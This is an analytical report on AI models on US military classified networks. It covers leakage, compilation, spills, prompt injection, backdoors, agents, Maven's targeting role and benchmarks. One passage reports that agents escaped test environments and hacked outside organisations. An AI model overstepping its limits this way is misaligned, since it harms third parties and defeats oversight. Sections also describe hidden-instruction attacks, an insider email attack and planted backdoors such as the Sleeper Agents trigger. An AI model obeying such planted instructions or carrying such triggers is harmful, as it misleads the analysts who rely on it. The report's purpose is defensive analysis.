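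Models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, note that larger models memorise more, and that a model can also leak a document by paraphrasing it. Even when a user isn't attacking the model, it could complete a routine email with a detail from a file the user has never been allowed to read.

They propose a strict rule that a user may have a fine-tuned model only if that user is allowed to read every document used to tune it. The rule gives these results for Ana and Ben.

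| Documents used for training | Who may use the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben |
| 1 and 2 | Ana |
| 1 and 3 | Ben |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Neither |

Training a model on an extra document may make it more useful but can also reduce the number of people allowed to use it. An organisation therefore has to look for a large group of people who are all allowed to read the same large set of documents. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, so Microsoft uses a shortcut. Its software takes each existing access list, gathers the documents that everyone on the list can read, and adds any other users who can read them all. Microsoft already sells a version of this to companies. In the military, compartments and special access programmes would probably keep many of the groups small.

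Other protections are less certain. Engineers can remove repeated passages before training, since models memorise these most easily, or filter the model's answers afterwards. They can also use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single document has much influence on the model. But a secret programme may appear in thousands of related documents, and adding enough noise to hide all of them would ruin the model.

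Training can copy the contents of secret reports into a model's weights, so the weights should be classified at least as highly as the most sensitive report. The maker could not take such weights back to its own offices to study or reuse. A thief who stole a copy could make unlimited attempts to extract what the model had learned, with no permission checks.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was nonetheless discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department would first test the idea on unclassified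 material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the military versions would be separate, which would at least keep secrets out of the commercial products.

These plans protect secrets better from outsiders than from insiders who shouldn't see them. A model trained on one command's battlefield assessments could repeat them to another command, even if it runs in an accredited building.

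### Classification by compilation

A model's answer can need a higher classification than any of its sources, even if the user is allowed to read all of them, because officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

Suppose one unclassified record shows an airfield ordering extra fuel, another shows a unit cancelling leave, and a third shows the same unit requesting interpreters for a particular language. Each record is routine, but if someone asks a model what the unit is preparing for, the answer could reveal a planned operation. People have always been able to make such connections, but a model can search thousands of records in seconds and will do so even for users who do not know they are assembling a secret.

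*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can infer sensitive information from seemingly harmless fragments, which bypasses permissions set for individual documents. Researchers call this the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies AI research agents that combine a company's private files with web searches. An observer who sees only the searches can piece together private information from several of them, even if no single search reveals much.

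If an analyst's agent searches databases that several organisations run on a classified network, the databases' administrators might work out what the analyst is investigating. The agent's model cannot search the web from that network, so foreign observers would not see its queries that way.

Software can easily set a minimum marking for an answer. If the sources are unclassified, confidential and secret, the answer should be at least secret. Recognising when the combined information needs more protection than any single source is much harder for software. Officials can write rules for combinations they foresee, but nobody can foresee them all, so a person who knows the subject still has to review important answers.

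The minimum marking can also be too high. If a model reads one secret report and twenty unclassified ones, an answer based only on the unclassified ones would still be marked secret. Thousands of such answers a day would make a lot of ordinary information harder to share.

On SIPRNet, a model could also combine several secret facts into a top secret conclusion, a problem known as compilation. The model's output would then put top secret information on a network that isn't allowed to hold it.

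### The pilot that uses AI to manage classification

The department plans to use AI on the labels themselves. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-assisted tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that the first small deployment is due within six months. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that a rollout was under way.

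Under the memo, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions if the pilot succeeds. An original decision is the first determination that a piece of information needs protection. The law assigns these decisions to designated officials, who now number in the hundreds across the department. Most other classification is derivative, meaning that someone applies an existing decision to a new document.

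In August the Air Force asked companies for information about building such a system and gave them a week to reply, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. The notice said the manual process prevented the department from sharing data fast enough for military operations. It listed outdated records, high error rates and frequent over-classification. DefenseScoop also reports a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. These problems affect AI assistants too, because a retrieval system that relies on wrong labels will withhold documents users need and show them others they should not see.

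Early research suggests that AI could help with derivative classification but should not work alone. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained language models to assign levels to declassified government documents. Their best model correctly identified just over 70% of the top secret documents and gave the rest a lower level. They had little training data, and some of the original human labels may have been wrong. They also used DeBERTa, which is much smaller and older than today's frontier models, and those may well do better.

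A model can make the same mistake as a human but repeat it across a million pages before anyone notices. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification and help information reach allies sooner. He also saw a risk that AI would misclassify material faster than people do, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from documents the department had declassified one by one. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use.

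### Spills between networks

A wrong label can put a document on the wrong network. DISA's cloud security guide calls this a data spill, which it defines as the transfer of classified or controlled information onto a system not authorised to hold it. Pasting a secret paragraph into the unclassified GenAI.mil portal causes a spill, as does copying a top secret file to SIPRNet.

DISA requires the military customer and the cloud provider to report a spill and respond immediately. In a traditional data centre, staff would take the affected disks offline and wipe them. That rarely works in a shared cloud, where other customers need the same hardware and the storage software makes many copies that are hard to trace. Instead, the guide relies on cryptographic erasure, in which the customer deletes the key to the encrypted data.

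The guide requires further steps:

- The customer must remove any unencrypted copy, such as one in the memory of a running machine.
- It must extend the clean-up to every affected backup.
- If the customer is using a finished application, the provider must supply tools for deleting individual files or database records. The customer controls these tools.
- The provider must have a clean-up plan that covers its own storage and processing systems.

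For an AI assistant, the plan has to cover copies as well as the original file. If an officer uploads a top secret report to an assistant at IL6, copies could appear within minutes in the conversation history, the search index, other users' answers and the activity logs. Each may have a different encryption key, and deleting the key to a shared index would make everyone's documents unsearchable until staff rebuilt the index.

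Staff could overlook the lists of numbers in the index because they do not look like text, but researchers have built tools that turn them back into words. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Chakraborttii and colleagues in which passages users had deleted remained in the index, and could be partly recovered, until someone rebuilt it. Changing the encryption keys at intervals stopped the study's tool from recovering any text. Even without this protection, the tool recovered almost nothing from medical notes, apparently because it handled medical language badly. It might also struggle with military jargon, but a foreign intelligence service could train a better one.

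A spill into training data is harder to clean up. If engineers find they have trained a secret-level model on a top secret report, they cannot remove the report from the weights by deleting an encryption key. They would probably have to restore a copy of the model saved before that training, or treat the whole model as top secret.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. Someone can put an instruction to the model in a document, hoping the model will obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

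Isolation offers limited protection because classified networks exist partly to collect what adversaries write. Intercepted messages, captured files and foreign news reports end up there. An adversary who expects American analysts to intercept a message could word it to influence their model.

The attacker's likely goal also changes. An outsider who plants text in a commercial system may want the model to send back private data. Getting data out of SIPRNet would be hard, but deceiving the analyst doesn't require a reply, so the outsider could still try to do that, for example by making the model leave a military unit out of its summary.

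Bhatt and colleagues describe an insider attack in which an employee sends a coworker an email with hidden instructions. When the coworker uses an AI assistant to write a reply, the assistant retrieves restricted documents and disguises their contents in the draft. The attack can succeed even if people review both messages.

In August 2025, Anthropic tested hidden-instruction attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without special defences and 11.2% with them. Models have changed a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to the models now on classified networks.

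The survey by Liu and colleagues has more recent results for defences against planted documents. Most of these documents contain false information rather than instructions. A filter from 2024 caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless material, but the attackers had not adapted to it. In a 2026 study by Jin and colleagues, attackers who knew how a detector worked got up to 96% of their documents past it. In another 2026 study, Yu and colleagues got past 70.3% of checks by a group of AI agents, apparently by planting sources that agreed with one another.

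The 96% figure is close to a worst case for a classified network, since an outsider would not normally know which detector it uses, and could not see the model's answer and try again. An authorised user could do both, but only 16 of the 118 studies considered such an attacker, so researchers know less about how well these defences would work against a disloyal employee.

Defenders can screen documents as they arrive, compare answers based on different sources, and mark outside text as untrusted. Some attacks will still succeed, so it also helps to limit the damage. If the model can retrieve only what its user may read and cannot take actions, a hidden instruction can mislead that user but cannot give them access to anything more. Links to the original reports can help the analyst notice what the summary left out.

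### Tampered weights and training data

A model may be unsafe before it reaches the network. Someone with access to its training could insert a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular word or situation, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then do something harmful. That person could be a foreign agent inside an AI company or anyone who publishes an altered copy of an open-weight model.

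Anthropic researchers built such models on purpose for the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without access to the company that makes it. Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, and in October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to insert a simple backdoor. About the same number worked for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and a subtler one might take more documents.

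Hash checks and malware scans during a transfer can rule out some kinds of tampering, but they cannot find a backdoor that was already in the weights when the maker released them. Engineers cannot read weights line by line as they can a program. They can test the model on many prompts, but they may never try one that contains the trigger.

Isolation makes a backdoor harder to exploit, because an outsider cannot type the trigger into a model on SIPRNet. The trigger could still arrive in an intercepted message, or it could be an ordinary detail such as a date or a place name. Testers can look for odd behaviour on realistic military tasks, and users can put important questions to a second model from another company. The second model is a weaker check if both companies trained on the same planted text.

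The government's guidance mostly concerns where data and models come from. In May 2025 the National Security Agency and its partners published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations to use reliable data sources, track where data has been, and sign it digitally to detect changes. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo also tells these agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

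In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The Pentagon can arrange this more easily with a company that runs its own model under contract than with one that has only published its weights. For an open-weight model, the Pentagon or its contractor would have to do most of the checking.

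### Agents that act

All these problems become more serious when the model is an agent. A person can ignore a bad answer from an assistant, but an agent may have moved a file, sent a message or changed a setting before anybody reads what it did.

The damage a hidden instruction can do therefore depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent uses its own account with access to many systems, an instruction hidden in one document could make it misuse all of them for someone who could not reach them directly. If it has only its user's permissions, it can do no more than that user could, though much faster. Administrators can reduce the risk further by granting the agent access one task at a time and requiring a person to approve anything that is hard to undo.

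Lawrence notes that several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. In four cases involving Claude, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but found that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A badly configured gateway could cause a similar failure on a classified network, and staff might be slow to suspect it because they believe the network is closed.

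Stanton expects the military to automate much of its cyber defence because attackers now move at machine speed. The Army is already building agents to hunt for intruders. But Stanton said he would not allow an agent onto the networks he defends if its operators did not understand what it was doing. He gave the example of an agent that changes a network setting and cuts off an infantryman's radio during a firefight. He suggested testing agents first on a "digital twin", a detailed copy of the network where mistakes harm nobody.

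This kind of caution makes AI tools less useful. The official who complained about GenAI.mil's missing API also told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, partly because the portal did not let the official build agents or connect it to an email inbox. The department had trained sailors to build agents in July, so the official may have meant agents that can work inside other software. Keeping an assistant out of the inbox does, however, prevent a hidden instruction from making it send email.

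## What do "data synthesis" and "situational understanding" mean in practice?

The Pentagon wrote in its release that AI models on its classified networks would "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". It did not define these goals or give an example of a task. It added only that the models would support warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning the department's administration. Federal News Network reported that it was not clear how the department planned to use the tools.

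All three goals could describe either office work or planning air strikes. A model synthesises data when it turns a folder of emails into a briefing note, and also when it combines drone footage and intercepted messages into a list of targets.

### Data synthesis

"Data synthesis" does not appear to have a fixed meaning in military doctrine, the armed forces' official guidance on how they operate. In machine learning it can mean generating artificial data, but here the department presumably means combining existing information into something shorter and more useful. That could involve at least six tasks:

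- searching for the relevant reports
- translating those in foreign languages
- extracting details such as names, dates and places
- merging reports that describe the same event
- summarising the result
- flagging contradictions between reports

A language model can attempt all six, but some of its mistakes are easier to notice than others. A linguist can check a translation against the original, but a reader can't tell from a summary that the search missed a report. If the model treats two events as one, the summary may read well and still give the wrong number of ships.

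The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), uses "synthesized" in a more demanding sense. People first process and analyse data to produce knowledge, then synthesise that knowledge. Taken literally in this sense, "data synthesis" would skip the processing and analysis, but the department's press office was probably not using the manual's definition.

### Situational understanding

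"Situational understanding", by contrast, is an established Army term. An Army manual defines it as "the product of applying analysis and judgment to relevant information" to work out how the variables of an operation relate to one another. These variables include the enemy, the terrain, the available troops and the time left. The definition dates from 2019, but the U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13* (2023), a newer manual on information, still refers readers to the older one on this subject. Other parts of the department may use the term more loosely.

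Understanding is the highest of four levels in the Army's account of how people make sense of a situation.

| Level | What it is | How people reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Unprocessed observations | Collection | A satellite image of a harbour |
| Information | Data with order and context | Processing | A tanker spent Tuesday morning beside a frigate |
| Knowledge | Information that someone has evaluated for its effect on operations | Analysis | The frigate has enough fuel for a long voyage |
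| Understanding | Knowledge combined with judgment, as a basis for action | Judgment | The frigate may sail before our supply ships pass the port |

Two people can reach different understandings from the same observation. In one of the Army's examples, a company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the start of the main attack. The battalion commander, who has other reports from the area, recognises it as a feint. A model could greatly improve the company commander's understanding by finding those reports, without making any judgment itself.

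The engineer Mica Endsley developed a similar model of what she calls "situation awareness", which is widely used in aviation. It has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot notices another aircraft, realises that the two are on converging courses at the same height, and foresees a collision. The *Master Training Book* (2021) equates situational understanding with Endsley's second level, comprehension, and calls it the "so what" of the data. The Army's version seems to also include some projection, because the Army expects understanding to lead to action, and a commander can hardly choose an action without some idea of what will happen next.

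Both models describe what people know. An AI model could therefore produce an excellent summary that does not improve a commander's situational understanding, because the commander does not read it or misreads it. To find out whether the department has met its second goal, evaluators would have to test the people who use the AI models as well as the AI models themselves.

### What the Army leaves to people

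The Army expects software to do much of the work on the lower levels. According to its 2023 manual, automated systems can sort through volumes of data that would overwhelm people, and can "provide a concise analysis or take an action". But the Army assigns the last step to people: "Humans then apply judgement to transform knowledge into understanding." It bases judgment on experience, expertise and intuition, and holds that tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily write down, belongs to "individuals, not technology".

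The commander's staff can share in this judgment, but the commander decides which course of action to take, how much risk to accept and where to send limited resources. Commanders remain accountable for the results even when they delegate authority to subordinates.

This division does not match what a language model can do. A model can write "the frigates will probably sail on Thursday", which looks just like a judgment. It can also list options and name the best one. The Army wrote its 2019 manual three years before ChatGPT came out, when few officers would have expected software to produce such sentences. The manual's rule can still work, but only if people can tell which sentences in a document contain judgments and a person takes responsibility for each judgment.

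### An example: forty reports on a port

Suppose a naval headquarters plans to send three supply ships past a foreign port on Friday. Four frigates are in the port, and the commander wants to know whether they are likely to interfere. An analyst uses a model on SIPRNet to help her write a one-page assessment.

1. The model searches the week's reports and returns 46. The analyst removes six that concern another town with the same name, which leaves forty. She also searches for the frigates' hull numbers, in case some reports don't name the port, but finds nothing new.
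2. The model translates twelve intercepted messages. One contains a verb that can mean either "load" or "charge", so the crew could be loading missiles or charging batteries. A linguist reads the original and decides that it means batteries.
3. The model extracts the time, place and ships for every event in the forty reports and puts them in a table with 61 rows. The analyst checks a sample of the rows against the reports, along with every row that mentions fuel or weapons.
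4. The model merges rows that seem to describe the same event, which leaves 23 events. A satellite image, a news article and an informant all put a tanker beside a frigate on Tuesday morning. The analyst agrees that this is one event, but she notices that the article and the informant both rely on the same harbour worker. She has two independent sources for it, not three.
5. The model flags a contradiction. One report has two of the four frigates under repair with their engines in pieces, and another has three of them refuelling for a voyage. Both can be true only if at least one frigate is taking on fuel for a voyage it cannot make. The analyst requests a new satellite image, which shows just one frigate under repair.
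6. The model writes a half-page summary with a link to the source of each statement. The analyst opens the links and then looks through the events the model left out. One matters, because the crews have leave until Saturday. She puts it back.
7. The model drafts an assessment that the three working frigates will "probably" sail by Thursday. The analyst has followed this navy for six years and knows that it refuels its ships every spring for a parade. She changes "probably" to "possibly" and adds the other explanation.
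8. The model works out what would happen if they did sail. The supply route is 300 nautical miles from the port, so a frigate that left at noon on Thursday and travelled at 15 knots would get there at 8 a.m. on Friday. A navigator checks the distance and the speed.
9. The model lists three options, which are to delay the supply ships by a day, take a longer route or add an escort. It ranks the delay first. The staff check that all three are feasible, and the commander chooses.

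The main paragraph of the finished page might read:

> Three of the four frigates have refuelled and could sail by Thursday, but the fuel may be for the spring parade, and the crews have leave until Saturday. If the frigates left at noon on Thursday, they could reach our route by 8 a.m. on Friday.

Everything up to the summary is data synthesis. The assessment and the calculation about Friday belong to situational understanding, and the options belong to decision-making.

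The model clearly recommends something when it ranks the options. Even an unranked list would have steered the commander a little, because the commander might not have thought of a fourth option, such as asking a diplomat to find out about the parade. The model's first draft recommended nothing, but it could have had almost as much influence. A commander who read that the frigates would "probably" sail, and did not know about the crews' leave, would have had good reason to delay the ships.

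Besides requiring that models only "support" decisions, a headquarters therefore has to decide which steps need a human check and give people time to do it. The analyst in this example made seven corrections or checks that changed or could have changed the page, and she would have had to skip most of them if she'd had only five minutes.

### The Maven Smart System

The closest system in use to this example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with a narrower aim. At that time, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to Stanley's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). The project's engineers built software that could watch the video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared.

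The fullest public account of the current system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers read unpublished Palantir documents. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its version of Maven. Maven can combine drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, which also shows friendly forces and civilian populations.

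Before Maven, analysts had to consult separate systems and sometimes carry printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said they spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems. Much of this improvement comes from connecting databases and would have been possible without a language model.

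Maven also helps to plan strikes. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone picture. When a user selects the target, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The ranking algorithm does not appear to be a language model. In the same program, the user can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result. Maven therefore makes recommendations as well as synthesising data.

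The available figures suggest that Maven saves a lot of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war in many ways, and the comparison does not show how accurate either team was.

Stanley told Congress in May that more than 50,000 people used Maven. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley's figure is probably better because his office runs the programme.

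### What language models add to Maven

The CDAO, Stanley's office, has confirmed that Maven contains generative AI models. These models let people question the system in ordinary language. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that this has opened Maven to a much wider range of users. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a modest use, in which Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts.

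Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described more ambitious uses to the journalist Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven*. He said language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software, and can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. In the port example, the last two tasks would be the assessment and the list of options, the parts that need the most judgment.

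CSIS found several tools built on language models in Palantir's documents:

- Maven Threads answers questions about documents that the user uploads.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people build functions that use a language model without writing code.
- Machine-Assisted Disclosure helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, partly by searching a library of the relevant policies.

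An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the official was timing, but they suggest that people inside the programme regard language models as part of targeting, not just a convenience for writing reports.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Stanley also told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets".

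The time the software saved is harder to establish. Stanley said in the same testimony that it had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time to synchronise targeting in the region "from weeks to hours". These are presumably different stages of the work, but he did not define either.

Officials and suppliers insist that people make the decisions. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that AI was not "picking the targets" and described targeting as a process. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan reports both of Sankar's remarks). That is about 14 seconds per strike, which is too short for that person to read a one-page assessment of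 each target, though other people may have examined the targets beforehand.

Senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) described Maven's role in stronger terms, saying the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. This is compatible with Cooper's statement if Maven recommends targets and a person approves them.

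The role of language models is less certain. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports in the Guardian and the Washington Post that Claude, inside Maven, helped select targets and plan strikes. According to Hvylya's summary of the Post's account, Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The summary does not separate Claude's role from that of the rest of Maven.

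Some specialists think this coverage exaggerated Claude's part. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes the assumption in much commentary that Claude was the main driver of target selection, and argues that Maven itself is not best understood as an "AI targeting system". A smaller role for Claude is plausible given how Maven works. Image recognition could find the targets, a conventional database could hold their coordinates, and the ranking algorithm could match them with weapons. Claude might then have done little more than let people query these tools in English. The public evidence is also compatible with a larger role.

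The evidence about Grok has the same gap. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss an environmental lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that the department submitted a sworn statement by Stanley, who said that Grok was in use within Project Maven and that Maven had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026) reports that the department went further, telling the court that the military had used Grok to aid those strikes.

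None of the quoted passages explains what Grok did. The government was trying to show that xAI's data centres were vital to national security, so it had a reason to stress the model's importance. CSIS, writing after the May agreements, believed that Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language models until then. Perhaps its researchers did not know about Grok, or Grok joined later in the campaign and the lawyers conflated the two facts.

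### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and other counts are slightly higher. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. The reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

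Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true even if Bloomberg's report is correct. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mistake came from an old database entry, image recognition, a language model or the people who reviewed the target.

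The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Data synthesis could be useful for this verification. If one record lists a building as military and a newer one shows a school there, a model that flags the contradiction may prevent a strike. This is the same task as in the port example, where the model flagged inconsistent reports about the frigates.

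The war also shows that the understanding Maven provides can be narrow. In July Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list, according to O'Connor's sources, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that such systems help generate targets but do not address whether more strikes will bring victory. In the Army's terms, Maven gave commanders much information and knowledge, but they still needed judgment to decide what the strikes could achieve.

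### Two readings of the goals

Some observers expect the May agreements to change mostly paperwork, and others expect them to affect the choice of targets.

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper" and that the models could help with everyday work such as read-aheads (short papers that officials read before meetings), forms and talking points. Kahn knows this work first-hand because she used to be a policy adviser in the department. However, she was commenting on the day of the announcement and did not suggest that she had seen the agreements.

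Use of the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, gives this reading some support. Stanley told Congress that staff had built agents there to search federal law and to give guidance on the law of armed conflict. People who work on SIPRNet and JWICS also prepare for meetings and fill in forms, so they would presumably use the same tools in much the same way if the department brings the portal to those networks as planned.

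Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the agreements would help the military "achieve absolute decision superiority". In a July letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren took this to suggest that the department intended to use the models in critical operations "such as target selection".

The phrase is weak evidence on its own. The department also used "decision superiority" in the release without defining it. That term normally means making better decisions than an opponent, and making them faster. The U.S. Army's *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information* quotes the Army's similar definition of "information advantage", which a force has when it holds the initiative in situational understanding, decision-making and influence over how others behave. Such an advantage could come from better targeting, but also from better logistics or from staff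 writing briefings in an hour instead of a day.

Other evidence supports Warren's conclusion better. In March, Cooper said that AI tools in the Iran war helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is close to a definition of decision superiority. By the time Warren wrote, the Justice Department had told a court that xAI's model, Grok, aided the strikes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is one of the eight companies. This shows that the Pentagon already had at least one of these companies' models inside the system it uses to plan strikes. It doesn't prove that the May agreements are for targeting, because the Pentagon had separate, earlier deals with xAI and OpenAI for classified work.

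Both readings are probably correct. GenAI.mil has many times more users than Maven, so most people in the department who use a language model are likely to use it for office work. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that AI tools are spreading through both office software and operational systems, and that people may come to treat them as normal in both.

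The same model could format talking points and summarise reports for a strike planner. The two uses would differ in the software around the model, the data it can reach and any limits in the company's contract. Warren asked Hegseth whether the department uses AI in target selection "at any stage", which is a better question than whether AI picks the targets. If a model translates an intercepted message and the translation leads an officer to put a building on the target list, AI has been used in selecting that target, even if nobody asked the model for a recommendation.

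## How well can current models do this work?

Current models can turn a stack of documents into a readable brief within minutes, and most of its statements will probably be correct. They most often fail by leaving out something important. They may also rely on one false document over several true ones. Nobody has published a test of these models on classified data, so the nearest evidence comes from invented documents, business records, forecasting contests and military exercises.

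The department has not said which model versions it runs, and newer models have already overtaken many of the models in the published tests. The exact percentages will therefore become outdated sooner than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

### Summaries and citations

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five models on five sets of documents. The researchers split each summary into individual claims and used four automated methods to check them against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. If a score is roughly the share of claims that pass the check, a model's 50-claim summary would contain two to six more failing claims than a person's.

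Many tests count any statement that isn't in the original document as an error, which penalises people who add correct background. This study accepted such additions if another credible source confirmed them. An intelligence brief needs the stricter rule too, because its readers must know which report each statement came from. Under the stricter rule, people scored below the models' average on only one of the five sets.

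Models also make errors when they link to sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two tests of "deep research" agents, which search for material and write a report with citations. In the first, on 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. In the second, on 100 tasks from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. An assistant that retrieves reports from a fixed store has an easier job than one that searches the web, but even at 94%, three links in 50 would lead to a report that does not support the sentence.

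### Writing a staff brief from ten documents

The closest public test to the port example is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which is built around mission analysis. Mission analysis is the first step of military planning, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models.

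Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes. Some of the reports in these documents are unconfirmed, and some of the figures do not match. Twenty models each wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the experts wrote.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, and Grok 4.6 came second. Across the main group of sixteen models, success depended on how much reasoning a requirement needed.

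| What the requirement needs | How often the models met it |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion that combines several facts | 49% |
| A judgment that no document states | 33% |

About 60% of the failures were clear omissions and fewer than 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements, though the researchers could not classify 28%. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reader who had not seen the documents would not notice the omission, but a planner would need to know which governments were meant.

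The models also made mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The briefs averaged three to five of these mistakes each. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest but ranked only fifth for coverage, so a headquarters' choice of model might depend on whether it is more concerned about these mistakes or about gaps in coverage.

The test's longest set of documents ran to about 40,000 words, which current models can take in at once, but the models still missed facts that one document stated outright. Letting them reason for longer did not reliably help. Removing the word limit raised scores, so some omissions came from a lack of space. A real search across Maven's many data sources could return far more text.

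The study's main gap is that no human staff wrote a brief for comparison. The researchers say writing one takes a planning team a week or more. A human team might also have missed a third of the requirements, particularly if it had only an hour. The grading is uncertain too, because four military planners agreed with one another only moderately, and the grading model agreed with their majority 78% of the time.

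A military user would also worry that a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, including all of its briefs on one of the crises. The department's versions may have different filters, but the department would need to test them on realistic military material before relying on them.

### When one document is wrong

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when a model finds a document that gives a direct but false answer. The model can answer each of the 100 questions correctly by combining ordinary records. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The researchers first let the models search the true records, then added one false document, such as a trade review that names the wrong supplier.

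| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
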